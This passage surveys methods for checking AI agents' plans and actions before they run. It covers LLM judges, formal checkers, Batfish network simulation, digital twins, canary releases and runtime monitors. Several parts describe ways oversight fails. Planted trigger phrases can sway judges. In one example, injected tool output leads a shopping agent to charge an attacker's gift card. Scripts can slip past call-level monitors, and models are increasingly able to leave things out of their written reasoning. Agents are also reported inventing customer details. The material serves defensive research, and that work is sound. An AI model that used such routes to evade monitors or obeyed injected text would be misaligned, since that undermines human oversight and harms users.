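*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated criticism on 100 recordings of people doing simulated household tasks, such as making coffee. A judge model commented on each action and marked unnecessary or missing steps. A second model then revised the sequence. This process repeated until the judge found no more problems, for up to five rounds.

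In a single pass, the four judge models found between 68% and 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, while a simple rule-based program found 22%. With repeated passes, they found between 62% and 90%, depending on the pair of models. The judges detected errors such as switching a microwave off before switching it on, or slicing the bread but never making the sandwich. They were worse at connecting distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also wrongly flagged some valid steps, such as going back for a second plate when setting a table.

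The researchers report that 96.5% of the sequences stopped changing within three rounds. A conference poster by Hariharan and colleagues describes these plans as "fixed", but they may still contain mistakes, because the process ends when the judge finds no more errors, even if it has missed some. Because people produced the original sequences, the experiment also can't show whether a judge misses the mistakes that a similar model would make as a planner.

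*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) adds temporal logic to the judge's instructions for checking household robots' plans. A model first translates the task into a formula, and a program checks the formula's syntax. The judge then looks at each action, the actions around it and the facts named in the formula, and may move, remove or add steps. No program checks the plan against the formula. In the paper's tea-making example, the formula only requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve, in any order, so a plan that served the tea first would satisfy it.

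With a Claude model as the judge, the average number of ordering errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47. Missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. Removing the logic step raised ordering errors only to 9.80, so nearly all of the improvement came from the judge. The original plans came from a very small model with one billion parameters and were extremely poor. The error count is also crude because it compares each plan with a reference plan position by position, so one extra step near the start can make every later step count as misplaced.

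### Checks written by the planner

A planner can also write tests that the results of its own plan must pass. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which a planner divides a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a judge model. A smaller model carries out the subtasks. If a result fails a check, the smaller model tries again, and after three failures the planner writes a new plan.

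The researchers compared these checks with a general-purpose judge that received only the subtask's instructions and context. The table shows the percentage of all tasks in which a wrong result passed.

| Tasks | Planner's checks | General judge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult programming | 23.0 | 71.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 55.4 | 65.4 |
| Questions about news articles | 21.2 | 18.8 |

On the programming tasks, only 28.4% of the results from the system with the general judge were correct, so the judge must have passed nearly every result, right or wrong. The planner's checks were much stricter, but they also rejected correct results in 21.6% of the tasks. On the news questions, nearly all of the planner's checks were instructions for a judge model instead of code, and they had no advantage.

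VeriMAP checks the result of a step after it has run. On a live system, such a check might reveal a missing snapshot only after the agent has deleted the server. The checks can also repeat the planner's misunderstandings. If the planner takes "in use" to mean only "carrying traffic", for example, neither its plan nor its check will account for the analysts' server C, which still copies data from A.

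### Translating the plan for a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared direct judgement with translation on a simplified version of PlanBench's plan verification task. The model reads a problem and a proposed plan in ordinary language, then classifies the plan as valid or invalid. The original task also requires the model to explain why a bad plan fails.

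For direct judgement, the language model gave its verdict on the plan. For translation, it wrote a formal model of the plan, with the starting facts, each action's preconditions and effects, and the order of the steps. It also wrote the goal as a formula in temporal logic. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan reached the goal. If NuSMV couldn't read the translation, the result counted as unknown.

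In the table, precision is the share of approved plans that were valid. F1 combines precision with recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Unknown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.6 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0 | 97.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5, translation | 6.9 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
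| GPT-5, direct | 0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

When NuSMV could read GPT-5's translations, they nearly always led to the right verdict on this benchmark, with an F1 score of 96.3%. GPT-4o's translations did little better than chance. GPT-5's score leaves out the 6.9% of plans with unknown results. It also doesn't show that translation helps, since both models did better when they judged the plans directly, which took GPT-5 only a third of the time.

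The score also doesn't show that the translations were faithful. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. A translation can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by leaving out a precondition that the plan happens to satisfy. A later plan might violate that precondition, and NuSMV would then prove that the wrong model reaches its goal. Unlike a direct verdict, though, a translation leaves a formal model that people can inspect and reuse.

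GPT-5's direct score is strong evidence against the older view that models can't check plans. The published percentages match a test of 491 plans with one wrong approval and one wrong rejection. However, the task description contained everything needed to judge each plan, while a judge of operations plans often has to guess what a tool does or whether a replica is up to date.

### What error rates mean for 1,000 plans

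Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad. A judge catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Good plans | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The judge reduces the share of bad plans from one in 20 to one in 172, but five bad plans still reach the live system, and a single one could delete the only copy of a customer's data. Of the 140 rejected plans, 95 (about two thirds) are good, so people who review the rejections may start to approve them without much thought.

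A better judge changes these numbers a lot. With GPT-5's error rates from the direct test, the judge would pass only about one bad plan in every 4,000 plans and reject three or four good ones per 1,000. Those rates apply only to problems described as fully as the benchmark's.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches 90% of this agent's bad plans. If the planner and the judge have similar training, they may misread a request in the same way. For example, all six models that Councilman and colleagues tested misread the same request to copy a file. If 20 of the 50 bad plans come from misreadings that the judge shares, the judge approves all 20. It catches 27 of the other 30, so 23 bad plans pass instead of five.

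Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, an average of 0.5 of the original five bad plans would still pass. But if it also shared the misreading, about 20 of the 23 would still pass. In either case, it would reject about 85 more good plans. Using a model from a different company may help, but Councilman and colleagues' six models came from several developers.

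Retries increase the chance that a language model judge will eventually approve a bad plan. Suppose the goal is impossible, so every plan for it is bad, and the agent submits a new plan after each rejection. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of approving each plan, the chance that it approves at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A sound validator would reject all ten. An organisation that relies on a judge should therefore limit the number of attempts and pass the request to a person when the limit is reached.

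Some text can also mislead a judge regardless of the plan's quality. Hariharan and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple trigger phrases raised the scores judges gave. An agent's plan may include text from emails, web pages or log files, where an attacker could have planted such a phrase.

A language model judge is most useful in addition to a formal validator. The validator can enforce the known preconditions and rules, while the judge looks for missing rules and doubtful readings of the request. If the judge can only flag problems and can't override the validator, its mistakes may delay a good plan but can't let through a plan the validator would have stopped.

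### Checking the plan or the stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a plan, and a judge could read that too. The reasoning may reveal a mistaken assumption, such as that B already has all of A's data. But the plan is better evidence of what will happen, as long as the agent has to follow it. If the reasoning mentions a snapshot and the plan doesn't include one, the agent won't take one. A validator would find this fault from the plan alone, while a judge that relied on the reasoning might miss it.

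Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. But a model can't carry out an action it left out of its plan if the system runs only the steps in the approved plan.

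## Trying the plan on a copy of the system

Formal checkers and language-model judges examine a plan without running it. Engineers also check plans more directly, by computing or trying out a change somewhere harmless and looking at the result. They commonly do this in four ways.

| Method | What goes in | What it predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview of changes | the desired configuration and the current state | what a tool would create, change or delete | whether the result works |
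| Test environment | the plan, run on spare equipment | whether the steps work and what they change | real users, and anything missing from the copy |
| Digital twin | the plan and recent data from the live system, fed into a simulation | how the live system would respond | whatever the simulation doesn't represent |
| Small first deployment | the plan, run on a small part of the live system | how the rest would respond | effects that are slow, rare or appear only at full scale |

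Terraform, a tool that changes cloud infrastructure to match a configuration file, offers a typical preview. According to *terraform plan command*, a documentation page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, the command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would remove the differences, without carrying them out. If an agent removed a server from the configuration, the preview would list the server's deletion but wouldn't show whether anyone still needs it. Some details don't exist until the plan is applied, so a sample preview from HashiCorp shows a new object's identifier only as "(known after apply)". A team can save the plan to a file and have Terraform apply that file, so an agent can't change the plan after the review.

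A test environment actually runs the plan's steps. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents emulated networks that ran router manufacturers' own software. The agents could enter commands, inspect the effects and correct mistakes before hidden tests scored the result. In 3,840 runs on 480 tasks, agents built on weaker models often failed because they ignored details in the task, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response. An agent may act differently the next time, so a rehearsal is better evidence about the commands it produced than about the agent. Engineers can save those commands and run them unchanged.

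### Computing where every packet would go

Networks are the strongest case for this approach, because a router's behaviour depends largely on text files that engineers can copy. A router's configuration determines which neighbours it exchanges routes with, which routes it prefers and which traffic it blocks. The router uses this configuration and its neighbours' messages to build a forwarding table, which lists where to send packets for each range of addresses. A small edit can have distant effects. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu et al., 2026) gives an example in which one preference setting on one router moves traffic to a completely different path through the network.

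Batfish is an open-source tool that predicts such effects before anyone changes a router. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe how it works:

1. Batfish translates the configurations of all the routers, from different manufacturers, into one common format.
2. The user supplies the conditions: which links are working and which routes outside networks announce.
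3. Batfish simulates the routers exchanging routes until no router's routes change any more. This produces a forwarding table for each router.
4. It turns the tables and traffic filters into a graph and follows sets of packets through it.

The last step lets Batfish analyze all possible packets, while an ordinary test sends only a few. A standard packet's source and destination addresses alone have 2<sup>64</sup> possible combinations, far too many to test one by one. Batfish therefore describes a set of packets with a logical formula about the bits in their headers. It stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no decisions. At each arrow in the network graph, it keeps only the packets that can pass. Where several arrows meet, it combines the sets.

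Suppose a router splits traffic for a web server between two routes, and a filter on the second route lets only remote-login traffic through. An engineer who sends one test request may get a normal answer because the request took the first route. Batfish follows the whole set of packets along both routes and finds that web requests on the second never arrive. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a Batfish query that compares two versions of a network and shows how the places a packet can reach differ.

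Batfish computed the forwarding tables for a real data-centre network with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes and answered 100 questions about which sources could reach a destination, all within five minutes on a laptop. In another case, an engineer expected to edit two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider, but found after several rounds with Batfish that ten needed changes.

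Checking every packet can also produce irrelevant warnings. A rule that A must reach B fails if the network correctly drops packets with a forged sender address. Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting the default search to likely traffic and by showing a packet that arrives and one that doesn't, side by side.

### Where the network's model falls short

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* points out that each Batfish run covers at most one set of conditions. The data-centre network above has 40,126 links, so about 805 million different pairs could fail together. Some networks can also settle into different states depending on which route arrives first. Batfish is designed to give the same answer every time, but the live network may settle into another state.

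Batfish's model of the routers can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that most errors came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined routing policy. They compare the model's predictions daily with data from laboratory and live networks.

A bigger obstacle is missing features. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's network, and it could not process any. Of ten network engineers they interviewed elsewhere, two had tried to use it in production and none was using it at the time. Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' software in an emulated network, then passing the resulting forwarding tables to the part of Batfish that traces packets through the network. This can reveal bugs in the manufacturers' software, which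 a general model of the protocol can't. In one partial outage at Google, an unusual but valid route announcement from one manufacturer's router crashed the routing software on another's. The emulated network still shows only one set of conditions at a time.

Checkers based on solvers can cover many link failures at once, but only for features that someone has modelled. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had coding agents add three missing features to such a checker. A program compared the checker's predictions with results from Batfish or emulated routers, and the agent fixed every mismatch. Each successful run cost between $19 and $42, and the final versions passed all of their several hundred tests. Passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof, and in several runs a version that had passed every existing test failed new ones written by a second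 agent.

Very large networks are another difficulty. Ding and colleagues tested Batfish on a server with a terabyte of memory. It took over an hour on a network with 3,000 routers and ran out of memory on one with 8,000. The 3,000-router network was only slightly larger than the one that took five minutes on a laptop, so running time depends heavily on a network's design. Ding and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 trace the routes, looking up only the configuration lines it needed. On networks with 50,000 routers, it found the right paths before and after a change in 99.5% of cases, in under an hour each. Accuracy fell to somewhat over 70% in harder cases with thousands of routers, such as several changes at once or traffic between data centres. Each answer covers only one flow of traffic, so even the results in simpler cases don't replace a check of all packets.

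### Agents that choose which checks to run

A tool like Batfish is useful only if someone asks it the right questions. *Aether* (2026), by Auge, Betts and colleagues at Cisco and the Swiss telecom company Swisscom, gives this job to agents. The system's digital twin combines a regularly updated database of the network with Batfish, performance simulators and other tools. A person or a separate program writes the change. Aether's agents read its stated purpose, assess which devices it affects, write a test plan and run the tests on a copy of the network that includes the change. A person makes the final decision.

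The researchers tested Aether with GPT-4o on eight artificial scenarios, such as replacing a firewall's rules. Each scenario had one good and one faulty version of the change, and Aether checked both ten times for each of several wordings of the request. It blocked 94% of the faulty changes. Its precision, the share of blocked changes that were faulty, was 64%. Since half of the changes it checked were good, it must also have blocked more than half of the good ones.

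Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where most changes are good. It rose to 89% when the researchers counted only the tests aimed at each scenario's main fault, which means many of the false alarms came from the other tests.

The lowest detection rate, 60%, was for a faulty backup path during router maintenance. Such faults cause no trouble until the main path fails, so they are also easy for people to miss.

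Auge and colleagues then recreated two past incidents from a large internet provider on a laboratory network of 25 routers. Aether blocked both faulty changes every time, in about seven minutes per run, with precision of 57% and 90%. In the second incident, a router announced that it could reach a whole range of addresses, but it lacked routes to some of them. Other routers sent it half of the traffic, which disappeared. A general connection test would have passed about half the time, but Aether's agents checked for the specific routes the change was supposed to move.

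Two incidents provide little evidence, and two of the eight artificial scenarios involved the same kinds of fault. Most of the false alarms in the recreated incidents came from an agent that wrote faulty database queries or misread the results. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Repairs that break something else

Aether tests changes produced outside it. Cornetto, a benchmark from ETH Zürich, uses Batfish to test repairs written by language models. For *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues generated working configurations for networks of 20 to 754 routers and introduced one to eight faults. They applied each of 77 fault combinations to a small, a medium and a large network, making 231 problems.

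Batfish computed how the working network forwarded traffic, and a program derived a list of requirements from the result, such as "traffic from this router reaches these addresses" or "this traffic always passes through the firewall". Each model received the network's layout, the faulty configurations and the requirements that no longer held, and had one attempt to diagnose the faults and edit the files. Batfish then computed how the network would forward traffic with the edited files.

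Two scores measure the result. Let *F* be the number of broken requirements that the repair restores, *U* the number it leaves broken and *R* the number of working ones it breaks:

- fix score = *F* ÷ (*F* + *U* + *R*)
- regression rate = *R* ÷ (*F* + *U* + *R*)

If ten requirements are broken, and a repair restores eight but breaks two others, the fix score is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, and the regression rate is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. The table shows five of the nine models, with all figures in percent.

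| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Problems fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |

Companies have released much stronger models since, and agents that can test and revise their repairs would probably do better, so the low success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The regressions are a more lasting reason to compute the whole network's behaviour before applying a repair, because testing only the original fault would miss them. Some models also diagnosed a problem correctly and then failed to repair it, so a repair needs this check even when the explanation for it is convincing.

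Cornetto derived its requirements from a network known to be correct, which operators may not have. An operator could derive requirements from the last version that worked, but these would include any faults that version already had. Cornetto also tests only one set of conditions, so it counts a repair as a full success even if the repair would stop working when a link fails.

### Estimating the blast radius of a repair

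Cloud applications are harder to predict than networks, because each service runs its own code. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, which simulates a repair and uses the result to decide whether a person must approve it. A language model receives a diagnosis and proposes repairs from a fixed list of five:

- restart a service
- drain it, which means moving work away from it
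- shift traffic elsewhere
- limit the rate of requests
- return to an earlier configuration

GuardedAct's digital twin contains a simple stand-in for each service. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded when its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer than before, or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The estimated blast radius of action *a* is:

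*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the target in the service dependency graph. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the fraction of simulated time that the service is degraded. If an action degrades a service of weight 0.8 for half the time and one of weight 0.5 for a fifth of the time, the blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

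A second formula combines this with *r*(*a*), a score for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) ÷ *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

*RC* stands for rollback confidence, and *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. Cai and colleagues set the reversibility scores using 30 hand-labelled recoveries. By default, an action runs automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and goes to a person otherwise. The table shows the results for actions with half the maximum blast radius.

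| Action | Reversibility | Rollback confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55 | ask a person |
| Drain | 0.20 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60 | run |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65 | run |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725 | run |
| Return to earlier configuration | 0.90 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95 | run |

The relative blast radius is never more than 1, so returning to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90. At the default threshold, this rollback always runs, even if the simulation predicts that it would do more damage than any other proposal. For example, a rollback to an old configuration that points to a deleted server would still run.

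The formula also measures damage only relative to the other proposals. If a restart is the only proposal, its relative blast radius is 1 and its score is 0.10, so it goes to a person even if it would do very little damage. If the language model adds a proposal that is four times as damaging, the same restart scores 0.775 and could run automatically. Whether an action needs a person's review therefore depends partly on what else the model proposes. An absolute limit on the blast radius would avoid this.

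### Five hundred trials on one application

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and an invalid setting, 100 times each. They counted the application as recovered if it was healthy within five minutes, and measured collateral damage as the share of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded.

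| Method | Recovery | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules written by people | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model chooses from the list, no simulation | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

The fixed list alone accounts for more than half of the reduction in damage compared with direct action. The rest comes from the simulation, the gate and the people who reviewed a third of the actions, and the experiment doesn't separate their contributions clearly. GuardedAct took 61 seconds on average to restore service, about nine seconds longer than the version without simulation.

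Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, but recovery rose to 94% when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.3, which sent only 5% of actions to a person. These results are hard to reconcile, because a gate that permissive should behave much like no gate.

All the trials of GuardedAct used one application and assumed a useful diagnosis. If the diagnosis names the wrong service, GuardedAct can approve an action that is harmless in the simulation but repairs nothing. GuardedAct also simulates each action separately, so it doesn't check a plan in which several actions depend on one another.

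### What a copy leaves out

A plan can pass a rehearsal and still break something that wasn't copied. In the case of the failing database, suppose engineers try the runbook on spare copies of A and B, and every step works. Nobody copied server C, which the analysts use, so the rehearsal doesn't show that deleting A stops C's updates. A digital twin has the same problem if C is missing from its list of dependencies. GuardedAct's blast radius gives a service no weight if the dependency graph doesn't link it to the target.

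Real load is hard to reproduce too. A spare server with little data may finish a snapshot in seconds, while the real one takes an hour and slows down under the extra work. GitHub's failover tests, for example, did not prepare it for the 2018 outage. Replaying recent traffic helps only if that traffic resembles what comes next. Five minutes of measurements from a quiet morning reveal little about the evening peak, and a 60-second simulation ends before a slow memory leak causes trouble.

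Many systems also depend on outside services, such as payment processing. A test environment normally replaces these with stand-ins that return the responses their developers expected, so it may not reproduce an outage, a new data format or a limit on the number of requests. Connecting the copy to the real services would make the test more accurate, but the test could then charge customers or email them.

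The live system may change after the test, and HashiCorp warns that such changes can alter a plan's final effect. Its hosted service discards a saved plan if Terraform's record of the system changes before someone confirms the plan. Aether repeats the tests for the parts of the network that changed. These safeguards work only for changes that the tools record, and catching a change made after the last test requires a check at the moment of action.

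### Starting with a small part of the live system

A small first deployment, often called a canary release, avoids many of these gaps because it uses the live system. Engineers apply a change to a few servers or users, compare their error rates and response times with those of the rest, and extend the change in stages if nothing looks wrong. A mistake affects real users, but fewer than it would in a full deployment.

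Rare faults can still go undetected. If a change makes one request in 10,000 fail, and the first group handles 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. After 30,000 requests, it is about 5%. Other faults appear only at full scale, for example when all the servers open extra connections to the same database.

The number of devices changed is a poor measure of risk. Editing one router out of thousands can redirect traffic across the whole network, as in the example by Ding and colleagues. Before changing a network, engineers can use Batfish to find out which traffic would move.

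Other actions can't start small. In the database runbook, engineers could send 1% of read-only requests to B and watch the results before redirecting the rest. But splitting the writes would be dangerous, because A and B would each accept data that the other lacked, as happened at GitHub. Engineers can't delete A in stages, so they can only postpone the deletion, for example until B has handled a full day of normal traffic.

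## Checking each action just before it runs

A plan can pass every check in advance and still do harm, because the agent may depart from it or the system may change before the agent acts. A runtime monitor sits between the agent and its tools. For each proposed call, it looks up any facts needed to apply its rules, then checks the call and the trace so far against them. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

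A monitor might handle the model's faulty plan for the failing database like this:

| Proposed call | What the monitor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| promote B | B is a replica | allow |
| delete A | no snapshot of A exists; traffic goes to A | block, and name the two broken rules |
| snapshot A | A exists | allow |
| redirect traffic to B | B accepts writes | allow |
| delete A | a snapshot exists; no traffic goes to A | ask a person, because the deletion is permanent |

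The agent recovers here because the monitor's feedback lists the broken rules. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a monitor that gives this kind of feedback and lets the agent retry a limited number of times. If the retries run out, the monitor permanently blocks the call and sends the full history to a person.

A monitor also needs evidence that the agent can't make up. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), an attacker has planted text in a tool's output. An unguarded shopping agent follows the text and charges a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The paper's monitor, LeanGuard, blocks this charge. It accepts evidence only from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

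LeanGuard blocks a call if a fact is missing or badly formed. The monitor in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) instead lets a call through if one of its checks crashes. This keeps a faulty check from stopping useful work, but it would be a poor choice for deletions.

According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, any such monitor must get control at every relevant event, be able to block that event, and resist tampering. If an agent can also run scripts, a script could delete A without calling *delete*, and a monitor that checks only calls to *delete* would not stop it.

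### Why blocking cannot make something happen

A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000) worked out which rules it can enforce in *Enforceable Security Policies*. At each step, the monitor has only the trace so far and the next proposed action, so a block is justified only if these already show that the run would break the rule.

The rule "delete A only after a snapshot" meets this requirement because any run that breaks it has a definite first bad step, the deletion, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Schneider represents a monitor as an automaton, much like the small machine that a model checker uses to track this rule. The automaton blocks every deletion of A until someone takes a snapshot.

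A rule can be treated as the set of traces it permits. A blocking monitor can enforce the rule only if every forbidden trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted trace. A rule that meets this condition is formally called a safety rule.

A monitor can't enforce the liveness rule "if the plan promotes B, traffic must later reach B" by blocking calls. Just after the promotion, no traffic has reached B, but a redirect could still send it there. After any finite number of steps, some continuation would still satisfy the rule, so the monitor never has grounds to block. Blocking also can't help if the agent promotes B and then does nothing, because there is no call to block.

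Designers can catch some missing steps by treating the end of a run as another action to check. *FIRE* (2026) describes rules that the surrounding software also evaluates when the agent tries to stop. If the agent has promoted B but not redirected the traffic, such a rule can trigger an instruction to continue. But the change may still be left unfinished if the redirect keeps failing or the agent crashes.

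A monitor that can also delay or add actions can enforce more rules. For example, it could hold back the promotion until the agent has also requested the redirect, then run one right after the other. This keeps the promotion from running if the agent forgets the redirect, though the redirect could still fail after the promotion has succeeded.

A rule with a deadline, such as "traffic must reach B within five minutes of the promotion", is violated at a definite moment, but no monitor can stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can stop someone from promoting B while B is behind A, but it can't keep B from falling behind.

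### Trigger rules and steered calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for monitor rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In this language, a rule for the database could look like this:

```
rule @protect_live_server
trigger
    delete
check
    gets_traffic
enforce
    stop
end
```

When the agent tries to delete a server, a short Python function checks whether `gets_traffic` is true. If it is, `stop` ends the run. The rule could instead ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a predefined action.

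The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agents. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. Other rules caught over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs and kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios. Checking took a few milliseconds.

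People wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle hazards nobody anticipated. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules, and its rules for the robot had a recall of 71%. One of them did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

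*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which steers the model towards a call that complies with its rules. A typical rule is that the agent must identify the customer before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the trace and the rules can all be true together, given any possible later calls. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

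Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and continue from there when it uses an open-weight model, but it has to send the whole prompt again with commercial models. Going back works better. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks this way and 37% with repeated prompts.

A rule such as "after opening a file, close it" never blocks the opening, because a later call could still close the file. Agent-C checks such rules when the model tries to finish. If one is still unmet, the run ends with an error, and the proof that Agent-C enforces its rules does not cover that run. Schneider's result predicts this limit on checking actions before they run.

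Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. They also wrote AgentSpec rules for the same policies and tested those rules with the open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | No guardrails | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
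| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | not tested | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | not tested | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | not tested | 43.5 |

With Agent-C, no agent broke a rule in any test. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B complied in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks. Part of the difference may come from the rule languages, since Kamath and colleagues report that monitors like AgentSpec can't express conditions on the data behind the tools. As in the Soteria experiment, Agent-C's perfect score covers only the rules the researchers had encoded.

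Agent-C made a bigger difference when users tried to get something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request 29% of the time without guardrails and never with Agent-C. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without guardrails.

A program can also correct a blocked call without the model. Sankar and colleagues describe an agent that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and tries to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, their program can change the call to 40 and prove that the new call complies. The program repaired 88 of 252 recorded calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Someone has to define which changes preserve what the user wanted. LeanGuard does not yet use these repairs at run time.

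### The verifier tax

If a monitor blocks an unsafe action, the agent still has to find a safe way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study that Dantas and colleagues describe, found that agents rarely did. The verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings. The study tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, three times on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench.

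In this study, the same language model planned, acted and verified. The verifier could reject an action up to three times in a row, after which the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs. The table compares a plain agent with one that had a separate planning step and a verifier with the company's policy. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed without a violation.

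| Model and tasks | Plain agent | With planner and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Safe completion was just as rare without a verifier, so the verifier's blocks can't be the main reason it was rare. Most violations involved customer or order details that the agent had made up instead of getting them from the customer or a tool. The verifier evidently missed many of these, since nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks still contained a violation. Sah and colleagues suggest using a conventional program to check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier result.

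The agents usually failed a task once an action had been rejected. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which the verifier or a tool had rejected an action. In retail, neither model recovered from a rejection on safety grounds, although GPT-OSS-20B had only three such cases. But the agents also did badly without any rejections. Across all runs with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of tasks when there were no rejections or failed tool calls, 18.7% when the verifier rejected something but no tool call failed, and 7.7% when both happened. The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The agents with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), partly because of the planning step.

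### Tests on stronger models

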